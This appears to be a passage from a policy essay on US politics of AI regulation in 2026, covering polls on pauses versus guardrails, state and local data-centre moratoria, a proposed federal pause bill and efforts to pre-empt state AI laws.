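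The federal government has relied on promises from technology companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord with the president that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and courts could not enforce it. Tom's Hardware described it as a promise to "self-police" AI development.

Legislators who write safety rules but let development continue are closer to public opinion than the pause polls suggest. About two-thirds of people support a pause when pollsters ask only about a pause, but when the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between guardrails and a ban, they chose guardrails by 66 to 21 percent.

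The guardrails in the survey were mandatory, which is a problem for this defence. The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, and 65 percent chose required while 22 percent chose voluntary. Voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. The White House accord is voluntary and company-led, so it resembles the less popular option in each question.

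The institute campaigns for mandatory standards, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which does not, found similar demand for regulation. In its survey of February and March 2026, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent said the government had done too little.

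State laws do some of what these voters want, though requiring a published safety plan is weaker than requiring specific protections in a model. Lawmakers are therefore close to majority opinion in letting AI development continue, but they fall well short of it by leaving most federal safeguards voluntary.

### Moratoria on data centres

The nearest thing to an enacted pause is a moratorium on building data centres. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose one, when Governor Hochul signed an executive order. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state's environmental department will issue no discretionary permits for centres that use 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already deemed the application complete. At the article's rate of 750,000 homes per gigawatt, 50 megawatts could power about 37,500 homes.

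The halt lasts up to a year and ends once the state finishes writing environmental standards. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium five weeks before the order (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). That bill covered data centres above 20 megawatts, and in July legislators had not yet sent it to the governor.

Maine's legislature had acted first, with a bill that would have stopped data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre planned for a town that had lost its mill (Hürriyet Daily News, *NY state pauses new large data center projects in US first*, 2026). In July, Data Center Watch counted 14 state legislatures where members had introduced bills to restrict new centres (*New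 York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Most restrictions in force were local.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November and found that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Of the 47 votes decided in 2026 by 4 November, 46 were for tighter limits, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

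Some reports overstated these results. No state held a vote on banning data centres, but the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) claimed that all ten states had voted for a ban. The article itself counted at least six localities that did. Many of the other measures applied only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days.

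The outright bans on data centres were popular where they were put to a vote. In Ohio, 76 percent of voters in Urbana and 77 percent in Hubbard supported one, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Portland, Maine, gave its facial recognition ban similar protection for half as long.

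### Whether opposition to data centres means support for a pause

National polls had been consistent with the local votes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed (49 ÷ 70). An August poll published by the news site Heatmap found 75 percent opposed. The two results may be closer than they look, because offering a neutral option lowers the percentages for both support and opposition.

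Across the November measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opposition to data centres thus held up much better between polls and the ballot than support for background checks on gun sales did in 2016. But the places that voted were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures were citizens' initiatives, which organisers had good reason to start where opposition was already strong.

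These votes are weak evidence of public opinion on an AI pause, because most of the objections are to the data centres themselves. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' concerns. Jamil Davis, a Black Voters Matter organiser in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Many opponents of data centres probably use AI, since two-thirds of Annenberg's respondents had used it at least a few times in the previous month.

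Some opponents may still be concerned about AI itself, since support for a local ban fell in the AI Policy Institute's survey when the alternative included AI guardrails and job protections.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill in draft as of March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Gizmodo reported that this law would have to require government approval of AI systems before release, keep data centres from raising electricity prices, prevent job losses and share AI's economic gains with the public. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 open letter in support.

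A national moratorium would restrict frontier AI more than New York's order does, because companies could not build data centres in another state instead. They could still train models in their existing ones or build abroad. The conditions for ending the moratorium are so broad that it could last for many years.

Congress has so far made more progress on electricity costs than on AI risk. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause. Senators from both parties supported the bill, which let them respond to complaints about electricity costs without requiring anyone to stop building AI.

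### Why a pause is harder to pass

President Trump is the most immediate obstacle. In Executive Order 14409, he rejected what he called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release, The Standard reported, although the order includes measures against national security risks. The Sanders–Casar bill would require such licensing. At the United Nations in September, Trump said of superintelligence, by then his term for AI in general, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

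He justified this by citing competition with China, saying that whoever won the race would win overall and that the United States was well ahead. The same concern divides people who take the risks seriously. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar in February. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

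His bill would pause American development without waiting for an international agreement, and would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Supporters can argue that the United States would have more credibility in negotiations if it had already stopped. Opponents can answer that China would have less reason to make concessions once its main competitor had halted. There is little evidence for either argument because no government has tried this with AI.

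Support for action against AI risk also does not guarantee support for this bill. Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement with China. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

The effect of industry money is harder to assess. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the technology companies, says they and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 in the data-centre votes. If that is roughly right, the companies failed to persuade voters who lived near a proposed data centre despite spending far more. Money may have more influence in Congress, where members have to fund their campaigns and few voters follow the details of a bill.

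Capital B also reported that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the midterms in support of Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates. Musk supports Republicans for many reasons, and the Los Angeles Times named him among the technology leaders whose calls for more oversight had put them at odds with Trump. It would therefore be wrong to treat the $474 million as spending against a pause.

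A single state would also struggle to enforce a pause. California has more leverage than most states because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. But if it passed a pause alone, the companies could move frontier development to another state, and the federal government might try to override the law.

### Attempts to stop states from regulating AI

Federal politicians have made several attempts to limit state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from Trump's spending and tax bill. That September Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill to block many state and local AI rules for five years. It had no cosponsors, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *H.R. 5388*.

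In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by order.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70 percent of voters would let states regulate AI, with 50 percent allowing it until Congress passes a federal law and 20 percent indefinitely. Sixteen percent would bar states from regulating it, and 14 percent were unsure. The Senate voted in line with the majority view, but the president issued an order that went against it.

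The Senate agreed with the public on the moratorium on state AI laws, but this does not prove that senators were following public opinion. Governors and state legislators from both parties had opposed the moratorium because it would have taken away their powers, and they influence senators more than polls do. An AI pause would not protect the powers of any comparable group of officials.

Voters are also less attached to state laws than the 16 percent figure suggests. The half who would let states act "until Congress" does could accept a federal law that replaced state rules. Including the 16 percent who would bar states from acting anyway, 66 percent might accept federal control once Congress had passed safeguards. Most of them would probably not accept a federal law that removed state rules without replacing them.
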